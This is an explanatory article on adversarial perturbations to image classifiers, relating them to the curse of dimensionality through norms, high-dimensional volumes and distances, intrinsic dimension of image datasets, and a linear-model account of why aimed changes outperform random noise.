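# The curse of dimensionality and why adversarial perturbations look like noise to people

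## Images as points, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually a digital image, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the typical case, in which the original and altered images look identical to people, but the model names the animal correctly only in the original. When magnified, the difference between the two images looks something like the static on an untuned television.

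The curse of dimensionality, an older idea from applied mathematics, refers to the difficulties that appear when a problem has many variables. A digital image has thousands of variables or more. Theorists have tried to explain adversarial examples by the geometry of spaces with that many dimensions, but how much the geometry explains is still an open question.

### An image as a list of numbers

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels and each pixel as three numbers, the intensities of red, green and blue. Image files commonly use 8 bits for each number, which allows 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) do this with their photographs in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*.

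Reading the picture's values in a fixed order gives a list whose length is the dimension, n. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a 224 by 224 one, a common input size for image models, has 150,528.

Two numbers specify a point on a map, three specify a point in a room, and a list of n numbers specifies a point in a space of n dimensions. The arithmetic of coordinates works the same way in such a space, even though nobody can picture it. Each value in an image lies between 0 and 1, so all images of a given size lie in an n-dimensional cube, written [0,1]ⁿ. The all-black image is at one corner and the all-white image is at the opposite corner. Brightening the red in a single pixel by one level moves the point by 1/255 along one axis.

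### Classifier, decision boundary and gradient

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to every point in the cube, including points that show no recognisable object. A neural network does this by computing a score for each label and returning the label with the highest score. The classifier therefore divides the cube into regions, one for each label (a region may consist of several pieces). The decision boundary is the surface where one region meets another and the two highest scores are equal.

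During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label. A procedure called backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each parameter. It can also hold the parameters fixed and compute how the loss changes with each input value. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, a list of n numbers that together give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the entry for one red value is 0.2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.002. This estimate holds only for small steps, because the gradient changes as the point moves. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation makes this computation efficient, so anyone with a copy of the network can compute the gradient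 quickly.

A perturbation is a list of n changes, δ, one for each value of the image. Adding it to the image x gives the altered image x + δ, which must stay inside the cube to count as an image. The perturbation is random noise if chance alone determines δ, and adversarial if someone chose δ to make the model make a mistake.

"Err" also needs a definition, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three. A model errs on an altered image if its label differs from (1) the label it gave the original, (2) the true label of the altered image, or (3) the true label of the original. For an accurate model and a tiny perturbation, these definitions nearly coincide, since the model was right about the original and the altered picture still shows the same thing. They differ for a perfect classifier, which never mislabels an altered image and so has no adversarial examples under the second definition.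 It can still have them under the other two, but only where a small change alters what the picture truly shows. Theorems about adversarial examples depend on which definition is used.

### Three ways to measure the size of a perturbation

"Small" also needs a measure. Three are in common use.

The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the original point and the altered one, by Pythagoras' theorem in n dimensions:

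$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$$

The mean squared error is the squared Euclidean norm divided by the dimension, ‖δ‖₂²/n. Its square root, the root-mean-square change, gives the typical change per value.

Suppose every value in an image goes up or down by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and full intensity. The maximum norm of this change is 8/255, about 0.031, whatever the size of the image. Its Euclidean norm is 8/255 times the square root of n, the number of values in the image, so it grows with the size of the image.

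| Image | n | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.00098 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 0.00098 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 0.00098 |
| 400 × 400, colour | 480,000 | 0.031 | 21.7 | 0.00098 |

A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 1.74, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each one by only 0.0045, a little more than one step out of 255. A claim that a model resists perturbations "of size 1.74" therefore means something quite different for a small image than for a large one.

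Very different changes to one image can also have equal Euclidean norms. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a Euclidean norm of √3, or 1.73. Changing all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 image by 8/255 gives almost exactly the same norm. The maximum norm is very different for the two changes (1 against 0.031), but the Euclidean norm and the mean squared error are nearly the same. Researchers use all three as stand-ins for what a person sees, although none of them measures it.

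Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no rational reason to treat two inputs differently if every entry of the perturbation is smaller than the precision of the data. An 8-bit image, for example, discards all information finer than 1/255 of the range. This argument does not depend on human eyesight, but it applies only to very small changes. A budget of 8/255 allows changes well above that limit. Those changes survive in the saved file, so the case for calling them harmless depends on people still seeing the same object.

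### The discovery in 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the phenomenon in networks that were then among the best at recognising images. They had expected such networks to be stable close to their training examples. If a network has learned to classify a point as a car, it should classify all points within some small distance the same way, because a tiny change to a picture does not alter what it shows.

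To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l and searched for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. They used a gradient-based optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's cost for the label l, and searched for a weight at which the network's output became l.

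For every network and image the researchers tried, the search found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen pictures so that AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, labelled them all "ostrich". They reported an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples. If that figure is a root-mean-square change, as in the paper's other experiments, the typical pixel value moved by about 1.7 steps out of 255. They had to magnify the perturbations ten times to make them visible.

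Szegedy and colleagues tested both adversarial perturbations and random noise on handwritten digits, using grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784. One small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, misread only 1.64% of the digits in the test set. Adversarial perturbations with an average root-mean-square change of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise (random changes that follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, though it was larger. At 0.3, about five times the adversarial size, the noise caused errors on 5% of the images. With a standard deviation of 1, a person can hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% right.

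Accidents of the training sample cannot fully explain adversarial perturbations, because perturbations made for one network can also cause errors in another trained on entirely different images. Researchers split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations made for a network from one half had a weak effect at their original size, causing errors on 5.9% of test digits in a network of the same design from the other half, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the perturbations were enlarged to a root-mean-square change of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size.

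Szegedy and colleagues end their paper by asking how a network can do well on new images but fail on images that nobody can distinguish from them. They suggest that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and still lie close to almost every test image, much as the rational numbers have total length zero on the number line but come arbitrarily close to every point on it. They say they do not know how often adversarial examples occur.

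Networks developed since 2013 are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, many of them with defences against attack, on photographs and computer-generated images. For every network, they measured a level of distortion at which at least 90% of the attacks succeeded.

### Where the curse of dimensionality comes from

The phrase "the curse of dimensionality" is more than half a century older than this discovery, and it originally had nothing to do with images. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions when each decision changes the situation for the next. In the preface to *Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1957) considers how to find the maximum of a function of many variables. The textbook method is to take the partial derivatives and solve the resulting equations. Bellman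 objects that solving many equations is difficult, even numerically and even when each equation is simple, and he calls these difficulties "the curse of dimensionality". In *The Curse of Dimensionality*, Ellis (2024) found the same sentence in a 1956 technical report by Bellman.

The usual illustration of the curse of dimensionality is a grid. Tabulating a function of n variables at every combination of M points per variable takes Mⁿ computations. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) works this out for M = 101: two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸, and six need more than 10¹², which would fill several terabytes of storage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a calculation by Bellman for ten stages with ten grid points per variable. At one a second, the 10¹⁰ evaluations would take about 2.8 million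 hours, or more than three centuries.

In mathematics today, the term has a stricter meaning. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension*, a problem suffers from the curse if the computation required by even the best possible algorithm grows exponentially with the dimension. This is true of numerical integration for many classes of functions, but not of convex optimisation. Other writers use the phrase more loosely for anything surprising about high-dimensional space. Ellis, for example, applies it to where the volume of a cube lies.

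The grid calculation shows why nobody can check the surroundings of an image point by point. Suppose an engineer wants to make sure that no adversarial example exists within 8/255 of a 32 by 32 image. Trying only the lowest and highest permitted setting of each of its 3,072 values would already require 2³⁰⁷² tests, a number with 925 digits. A random sample would cover a negligible part of the surroundings. An attacker, by contrast, needs to find only one point that works, and one run of backpropagation gives a promising direction for all 3,072 values at once.

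The amount of computation a search takes does not explain why adversarial perturbations exist. We need one explanation for why the model changes its answer after such a small step, when larger random steps so often leave it unchanged, and another for why a person does not change theirs or even notice that the picture is different. Geometry can help explain the model's behaviour directly, because a classifier divides the cube into regions. The person's answer also depends on how human vision treats faint, fine-grained patterns, which cannot be worked out from the geometry of the cube.

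## How volumes and distances change as dimensions are added

An image has an adversarial example when it lies very close to a region of the cube [0,1]ⁿ with the wrong label. In a room, most points are usually far from a region that fills a tenth of the space. In 150,528 dimensions, a region with the same share of the volume can be so close to every point that the change needed to reach it is invisible. Whether it is that close depends on the region's shape and on the norm used to measure distance.

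### A cube that holds a tenth of the volume

Take a smaller cube with edges of length e and put it in one corner of the unit cube. Its volume is e multiplied by itself n times, or eⁿ. The unit cube has a volume of 1, so for the smaller cube to hold a fraction r of it, eⁿ must equal r, which gives

$$e = r^{1/n}$$

On a line of length 1 (n = 1), a segment containing a tenth of the volume has length 0.10. In a unit square, a smaller square containing a tenth of the area has an edge of 0.32, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. The edge grows to 0.46 in three dimensions, 0.79 in ten and 0.98 in a hundred. Each added dimension multiplies the volume by the edge length once more, and that length is below 1, so the edge has to be closer to 1 to keep the product at a tenth.

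| n | Edge of the cube holding 10% | Share of the unit cube inside its largest ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.524 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.98 | about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 3,072 | 0.9993 | about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ |
| 150,528 | 0.999985 | less than 10⁻³⁴²⁰⁰⁰ |

Statisticians use the growing edge to explain why some prediction methods fail when there are many variables. One is k-nearest-neighbour averaging, which Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) describe in *Overview of Supervised Learning*, a chapter of their textbook. To predict the value at a point x, the method finds the k training examples closest to x and averages their known values. This works if those examples are close enough to resemble x.

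Suppose 10,000 examples are scattered evenly over the cube, and we want to average about ten of them, a thousandth of the total, from a cube-shaped neighbourhood. Morgenshtern and Solomon calculate in their lecture notes, *MLISP*, that the neighbourhood's edge must be 0.03 in two dimensions but 0.5 in ten. In ten dimensions, the "neighbours" therefore come from half the range of every variable.

Averaging over fewer examples does not shrink the neighbourhood much. In ten dimensions, a neighbourhood with 1% of the examples instead of 10% still has an edge of 0.63. Bourel (2019) also notes in *Curse of dimensionality* that an average over fewer examples varies more from sample to sample. Collecting more examples soon becomes impossible as dimensions are added. Keeping five examples for every unit of length along each axis takes 5ⁿ examples in n dimensions, which is about 10⁷⁰ when n is 100.

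Morgenshtern and Solomon also scatter 100 examples over a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1 and use them to predict a known function, which equals 1 at the centre and falls off quickly with distance. Their method predicts the value at the centre by taking the function's value at the nearest example. In ten dimensions, the nearest example is more than 0.5 away in over 90% of samples. The function has dropped to 0.14 at that distance, so in those samples the method predicts less than 0.14, although the correct value is 1.

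A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. If 50,000 such images were spread evenly over a cube with edges of length 1, a cubic neighbourhood containing ten of them would have an edge of 0.997, nearly as long as the cube's. Real images are not spread evenly, and learning from them would be hopeless if they were.

### The ball inside the cube and the volume near the surface

The largest ball that fits inside the unit cube has a radius of 1/2 and touches the middle of every face. In a square it is a disc that covers 78.5% of the area. The general formula for its share of the volume, which SLDS LMU's *Curse of Dimensionality*, a set of slides for a machine-learning course, derives from the volume of a ball, is

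$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,\Gamma(n/2+1)}$$

Here Γ(n/2 + 1) extends the factorial of n/2 to odd n. Factorials grow faster than any fixed number raised to the nth power, so the share approaches zero as n increases. In Bourel's simulation of 100,000 random points in the cube, the ball contained 52.3% of the points in three dimensions and 0.2% in ten.

The ball fills a smaller share of the cube as the number of dimensions, n, grows because random points in the cube lie farther from the centre. If a coordinate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its squared difference from 1/2 averages 1/12. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of n such squares, so it averages n/12. For n = 3, this is 1/4, the square of the ball's radius. The radius stays at 1/2, but for n = 3,072 a typical point is 16 units from the centre and the corners are 27.7 units away, so almost all the cube's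 volume lies towards its corners.

The volume of a ball of fixed radius eventually shrinks as dimensions are added. TH Köln's *An Interactive Guide to the Curse of Dimensionality* shows that the volume of a ball of radius 1 increases up to dimension 5 and then declines towards zero.

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Shrinking a ball in n dimensions to a fraction 1 − ε of its radius multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the outer shell holds the remaining fraction, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. In 20 dimensions, the outer fifth of the radius holds 98.8% of the volume.

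The same calculation applies to a region of any shape, because shrinking it by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 0.99ⁿ. At n = 3,072, the shrunken copy has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the original volume. This is easier to see for the unit cube, where a point is close to the surface if any one of its values is close to 0 or 1. A random grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and the chance that at least one of them is within one grey level of black or white is 99.8%.

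When n is large, most points drawn at random from the region for a label lie close to the decision boundary, relative to the size of the region. Photographs are not random points of the cube, however, so we cannot use this calculation to work out how far a photograph lies from the boundary.

### From the cube to images

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the cube holding a tenth of the volume has an edge of 0.999985. If this cube sits in the corner with the all-black image, it contains every image whose values are all at most 0.999985. Any other image can be moved into the cube by lowering its brightest values to that limit. This changes no value by more than 0.000015, or about 1/256 of one grey level, so every image is within that distance, in the maximum norm, of a region that fills only a tenth of the space.

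The Euclidean distance is also tiny. Even for the all-white image, where all 150,528 values have to change, it is about 0.006.

A region can fill far less than a tenth of the cube and still come close to every image. If we shorten each edge by one grey level, to 254/255, the smaller cube has a volume of about 10⁻²⁵⁷, but no image is more than one grey level away from it. If a classifier labelled only the points in this smaller cube "ostrich", random sampling would almost certainly never find one, yet changing pixel values by at most one grey level would be enough to get any picture labelled "ostrich".

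This example depends as much on the shape of the cube as on the number of dimensions. The slab of all images whose first value, say the red of the top left pixel, is below 0.1 also holds exactly a tenth of the volume, whatever n is. But an image with full red in that pixel is 0.9 away from the slab, because only the first value affects the distance and it has to fall from 1 to 0.1. About 87% of the unit cube lies more than 8/255 from the slab in the maximum norm, regardless of the number of dimensions.

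Other boxes fall between the slab and the small cube, restricting some of the values and leaving the rest free. A box that holds a tenth of the volume and restricts j values equally must keep each of them below 0.1^(1/j), so the farthest image is 1 − 0.1^(1/j) away in the maximum norm. This distance is 0.9 for the slab, where j = 1, and falls below 8/255 once j reaches 73. A region can therefore come within the usual adversarial budget of every image without depending on all 150,528 values, but it has to depend on more than a few.

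Whether a model has adversarial examples within a given maximum-norm distance depends on the shape of its regions as well as their volume. An actual network's regions could be more like the small cube or more like the slab, depending on what the network has learned. Shape matters less in the Euclidean norm, because even the slab's 0.9 is a short distance in a space this large. Theorems under which adversarial examples are unavoidable rely on sets that expand to fill the space in a similar way.

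### Distances between random points

The distance between two random images gives a standard for what counts as short. If each value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the difference between two corresponding values has a mean square of 1/6 and a mean fourth power of 1/15. The squared difference therefore has a variance of 1/15 − 1/36, or 7/180.

The squared Euclidean distance between the images is the sum of n such squared differences. Since the values are independent, their means and variances add up:

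$$\text{mean of } D^2 = \frac{n}{6}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } D^2 = \sqrt{\frac{7n}{180}}$$

For n = 3,072, the mean squared distance is 512, so a typical distance is about 22.6. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use 512 as a reference value in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

A small change in D² changes D by that amount divided by 2D, so the standard deviation of D is the standard deviation of D² divided by 2√(n/6). This equals √(7/120), or about 0.24. The n cancels, so distances grow in proportion to √n while their spread stays the same.

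| n | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 100 | 4.08 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | 0.24 | 1.1% |
| 150,528 | 158 | 0.24 | 0.15% |

Two random points in a room may be almost touching or at opposite ends, but nearly all pairs of random points in the space of 224 by 224 color images, with color values scaled from 0 to 1, are between 157 and 159 units apart.

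The Euclidean norm of a change of 8/255 to every value also grows with √n, from 1.74 for the smaller image size to 12.2 for the larger. Both norms are about a thirteenth of the typical distance between random images of the same size, so adding dimensions does not make the perturbation smaller relative to that distance. Relative to the spread of 0.24, the perturbation grows from about 7 times the spread to about 50 times.

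### Nearest and farthest neighbours

Database researchers ran into this problem when they built systems to find the stored item most similar to a query. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) asked in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* whether the nearest item is still noticeably closer than the others when there are many dimensions. They call a query unstable if most data points are less than (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest one, for some chosen small ε.

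Their theorem assumes a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query point drawn independently of them. It has one further condition. For some positive constant p, raise the distance between the query and a data point to the power p and divide by the mean. The variance of this ratio must go to zero as the dimension grows:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{D^p}{E[D^p]}\right) \to 0$$

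Under these conditions, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest converges to 1 as dimensions are added. For any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest approaches 1.

Uniform random images meet the condition. With p = 2, the variance is (7n/180)/(n/6)², or 1.4/n. Among a million random points in 3,072 dimensions, the farthest from a query is only about 10% farther away than the nearest. In 150,528 dimensions, the gap is about 1.4%.

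The values need not be independent for the theorem to apply. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which the theorem's condition holds even though every variable correlates with every other and later variables vary more than earlier ones. The condition also holds when each new variable varies less than the one before, with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first few variables do not dominate the distance in that case. But it fails if all the variables are copies of one another, because the points then lie on a diagonal line and the problem has only one dimension.

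A theorem about limits does not show how soon the effect appears, so the researchers ran simulations with a million data points and 1,000 queries. In one dimension, the farthest point was on the order of 10⁷ times as far from the query as the nearest. This ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude by ten dimensions, and by 20 dimensions it was 4. Correlated variables gave almost the same results as independent ones.

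### The choice of norm

Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, investigated whether a different way of measuring distance would help. They compared a family of norms with a parameter p:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, the p-norm is the Euclidean norm. With p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes, called the Manhattan distance because it measures a walk along a grid of streets. As p increases, large individual changes count for more, and in the limit only the largest counts, which gives the maximum norm.

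The gap between the farthest and the nearest distance is proportional to n^(1/p − 1/2), where n is the number of dimensions. The gap grows with n for the Manhattan distance (p = 1), stays bounded for the Euclidean distance (p = 2), as the constant spread of 0.24 would suggest, and shrinks to zero for p = 3 and above. For uniform data, the relative contrast, which is this gap divided by the nearest distance, falls in proportion to 1/√n for every p analysed, but a factor of 1/√(2p + 1) makes it somewhat larger when p is small.

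"On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space" reports an experiment that drew ten random points 1,000 times and compared Manhattan and Euclidean distance by relative contrast, which is the difference between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. Manhattan distance had the higher contrast in 85.0% of trials in two dimensions and in 98.2% in 100 dimensions. The two distances belong to a family with a parameter p, which is 1 for Manhattan and 2 for Euclidean. Values of p below 1 gave still better contrast, and the paper recommends them for searching and grouping data. But a lower p only slows the loss of contrast, and high contrast does not guarantee that the nearest item is the most usefully similar one.

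The maximum norm, which researchers often use to limit adversarial perturbations, is at the unfavourable end of this family. Two random images almost certainly differ by nearly the full range in at least one value. The median distance between them is about 0.985 out of a possible 1 at n = 3,072, and about 0.998 at n = 150,528. Yet at the larger size, each image is within 0.000015 of the cube that holds a tenth of the volume. Both can be true because the nearest point of the cube is a slightly darkened copy of the image, which a random draw would never produce.

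### Random directions are almost perpendicular

The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its length. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Choose one direction and call it the first axis. Now pick a second direction at random, as a list u of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. The cosine of the angle between the two is simply u₁, the first entry. No axis is special to a random direction, so all n squares have the same average, and because they add up to 1, that average must be 1/n. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore

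$$\sqrt{E[u_1^2]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The root-mean-square cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, so random directions are often fairly well aligned. At n = 3,072 it is 0.018, an angle of about 89 degrees, and at n = 150,528 it is 0.0026, or 89.85 degrees. Large cosines also become extremely rare. At n = 3,072, only about 3 in 100 million random directions have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 with a direction chosen beforehand.

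A plane can contain at most two mutually perpendicular directions, so any third direction lies partly along at least one of them. A space of n dimensions can contain n, and a random vector's length is spread across all of them, so when n is large, very little of it lies along any one.

The length of random noise is easy to predict in high dimensions. Gaussian noise in n dimensions with standard deviation σ has a Euclidean norm close to σ√n, and the norm varies by only about 0.7σ from one draw to the next. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to handwritten digits, with n = 784. That noise must have had a norm of about 2.8 nearly every time, give or take 0.07, so the draws differed almost entirely in direction.

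Changing every value in a 224 by 224 color image by 8/255 moves the image 12.2 units. A movement of that length in a random direction typically carries the image only 12.2/√n, or 0.03 units, along any direction chosen beforehand, where n is the number of values in the image. A movement aimed in the chosen direction carries it the full 12.2 units, 388 times as far.

Random noise also barely changes the distance to other images. If a second image is 158 units away, a random movement of 12.2 units is almost perpendicular to the line between the images, so by Pythagoras' theorem the new distance is √(158² + 12.2²), an increase of about 0.5. Moving straight towards the second image reduces the distance by 12.2, which brings the two closer than unrelated random images would ever be. High dimension alone explains why a deliberate change can do things that random noise of equal length practically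 never does, but it doesn't determine whether a model has a direction in which 12.2 units are enough to change its answer.

### Real images vary in far fewer ways

Nearly every calculation so far has treated the n values as independent, but in a photograph they are not. A pixel in a blue sky is usually next to another blue pixel, while a picture made of independent random values looks like static. Uniform random images are therefore a poor model of photographs.

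Correlation between values can restore some of the variation in distances. Suppose each 224 by 224 image consists of 196 grey squares, each 16 pixels wide and with its own random shade. The image still has 150,528 values, but all 768 values in a square are the same. The typical distance between two such images is still about 158, but its standard deviation is √768 times as large as before, 6.7 instead of 0.24. This is 4.2% of the distance, the same percentage as for images with only 196 values, all independent. The relative spread therefore depends on the number of independent shades, not on the number of recorded values.

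This smaller number is usually called the intrinsic dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines it using a manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface generalised to any number of dimensions. Close to any point, a manifold looks like a flat space of d dimensions, just as the ground looks flat to someone standing on the Earth, so d coordinates are enough to specify a position there. The intrinsic dimension is d. For example, the surface of a cylinder lies in three-dimensional space, but a height and an angle identify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two.

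The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data in n-dimensional space lie on or near a d-dimensional surface, with d much smaller than n. A photograph of a mug still shows a mug if the camera turns slightly or the light dims, and each change moves the image along the surface. Setting each pixel independently would almost always produce an image off the surface.

Data with low intrinsic dimension can be an exception to the theorem about neighbours. Beyer and colleagues generated points with up to 100 values, each point calculated from only two random numbers. The contrast between near and far neighbours remained as strong as in one or two dimensions. Tightly clustered data can also be an exception. If the query falls inside a cluster, that cluster is clearly closer than the rest, although its points may be about equally far from the query.

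Another test used real images, represented by about 13,500 colour histograms, which list how much of each colour a picture contains. After the histograms were compressed to 64 values each, 15% of the queries had at least half the data within three times the distance to the nearest point. The contrast between near and far points was greater than in uniform data, where the farthest point in 20 dimensions was only four times as far away as the nearest, but much smaller than intuition from two or three dimensions would suggest.

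### Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of images

Researchers cannot count the independent ways in which photographs vary, so they estimate the number from samples. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. If data fill d dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance t grows in proportion to tᵈ. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the number of points by four in two dimensions and by about a thousand in ten.

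Call the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₖ, starting with the shortest. The estimated dimension around that image is

$$\hat d = \frac{k-1}{\ln(t_k/t_1) + \ln(t_k/t_2) + \dots + \ln(t_k/t_{k-1})}$$

If the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is large. The method thus infers the dimension from how concentrated the distances are. It assumes that the density of the data is constant within each small neighbourhood, which may not be true of images.

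Using between 3 and 20 neighbours, Pope and colleagues estimated that MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 7 to 13 dimensions and that CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures, has 13 to 26. Their estimate for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values each, was 26 to 43. To check the method, they used an image generator to produce pictures of one breed of dog, varying only ten of its 128 input numbers. The true dimension of these pictures was therefore at most ten, and the estimates settled around ten.

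They then tested whether learning depends on the intrinsic dimension or the number of pixels. They trained networks to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds, varying the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 while keeping the images at 32 by 32 pixels. The networks needed more examples to reach a given error when the intrinsic dimension was higher. Then they held the intrinsic dimension at 128 and enlarged the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side. This increased the number of values 256-fold but had little or no effect on the number of examples needed. The result helps explain how networks can learn from images even though neighbour averaging does so badly with evenly scattered data. The experiment measured errors only on unperturbed pictures, so it doesn't show whether extra pixels make a network easier to attack.

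These estimates are uncertain. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports much higher figures for handwritten digits (66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9) and cites work that found that the neighbour-based method severely underestimates the dimension. The higher figures come from diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images. To do this, a network has to learn which directions lead back to the data, which gives information about how many directions run along the data.

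Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on image resolution. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports an estimate of 97.0 dimensions for MNIST at its original 28 by 28 pixels and 29.8 when the digits are shrunk to 12 by 12. The number of pixels fell by a factor of 5.4 and the estimate by a factor of 3.3. If finer images really can vary in more independent ways, intrinsic dimension depends partly on the camera as well as the scene.

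Researchers also disagree about how to estimate intrinsic dimension. Salvatore and colleagues used each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours and estimated about 20 dimensions for the pictures in a single CIFAR-10 class. They warn that this method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it. Pope and colleagues had rejected the same method after preliminary experiments because it gave unreasonable results for some images. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) point out in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* that the original proof for a leading diffusion-based estimator assumed that surfaces are flat, which they call highly unrealistic.

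Images may not all lie on one surface with a single dimension. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a collection of low-light images, mentions that different classes of image may lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions. Its images had a lower estimated dimension than standard collections, as expected of video frames that closely resemble one another. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) calls low intrinsic dimension an "empirical and conjectural premise" and adds that real images lie near such a surface, not exactly on it.

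Still, all these estimates are far below the number of values in an image. The estimate of 152 dimensions for a digit is less than a fifth of the image's 784 values, and the highest neighbour-based estimate for ImageNet, 43, is about 0.03% of 150,528. The ImageNet estimate describes how photographs vary, but an attacker can change all 150,528 values. If photographs vary in 43 directions around a given image, a random perturbation has on average about 0.03% of its squared length in those directions, and the rest moves the image off the surface where photographs lie.

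## Why many tiny changes flip a model when random noise does not

An aimed perturbation works better than random noise only if a small step in some direction changes the model's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a model that adds up its inputs can have such a direction if it has enough inputs, and that neural networks are similar enough to share this weakness.

### Adding up small changes

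The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each value of the image by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

A perturbation δ shifts this score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most ε. The best choice is to raise a value by ε if its weight is positive and lower it by ε if its weight is negative. Every product then adds to the score, and the total shift is

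$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon m n$$

where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs. The maximum norm of the perturbation is ε however many values there are, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n if m stays the same.

For example, if n = 150,528, the average weight is 0.01 and ε = 1/255 (one grey level), the shift is 5.9. Logistic regression, a common linear method, converts the score into a probability. A score of 3 corresponds to 95%, and lowering it by 5.9 reduces the probability to 5%.

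Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. About half the products raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. If all the weights have size m, each product has variance (εm)². These variances add up to n(εm)², so the typical shift is the square root, εm√n. In the example this is 0.015, which changes the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The planned perturbation shifts the score √n times as far: 28 times for a 28 by 28 digit, 55 times for a 32 by 32 colour image and 388 times for a 224 by 224 one.

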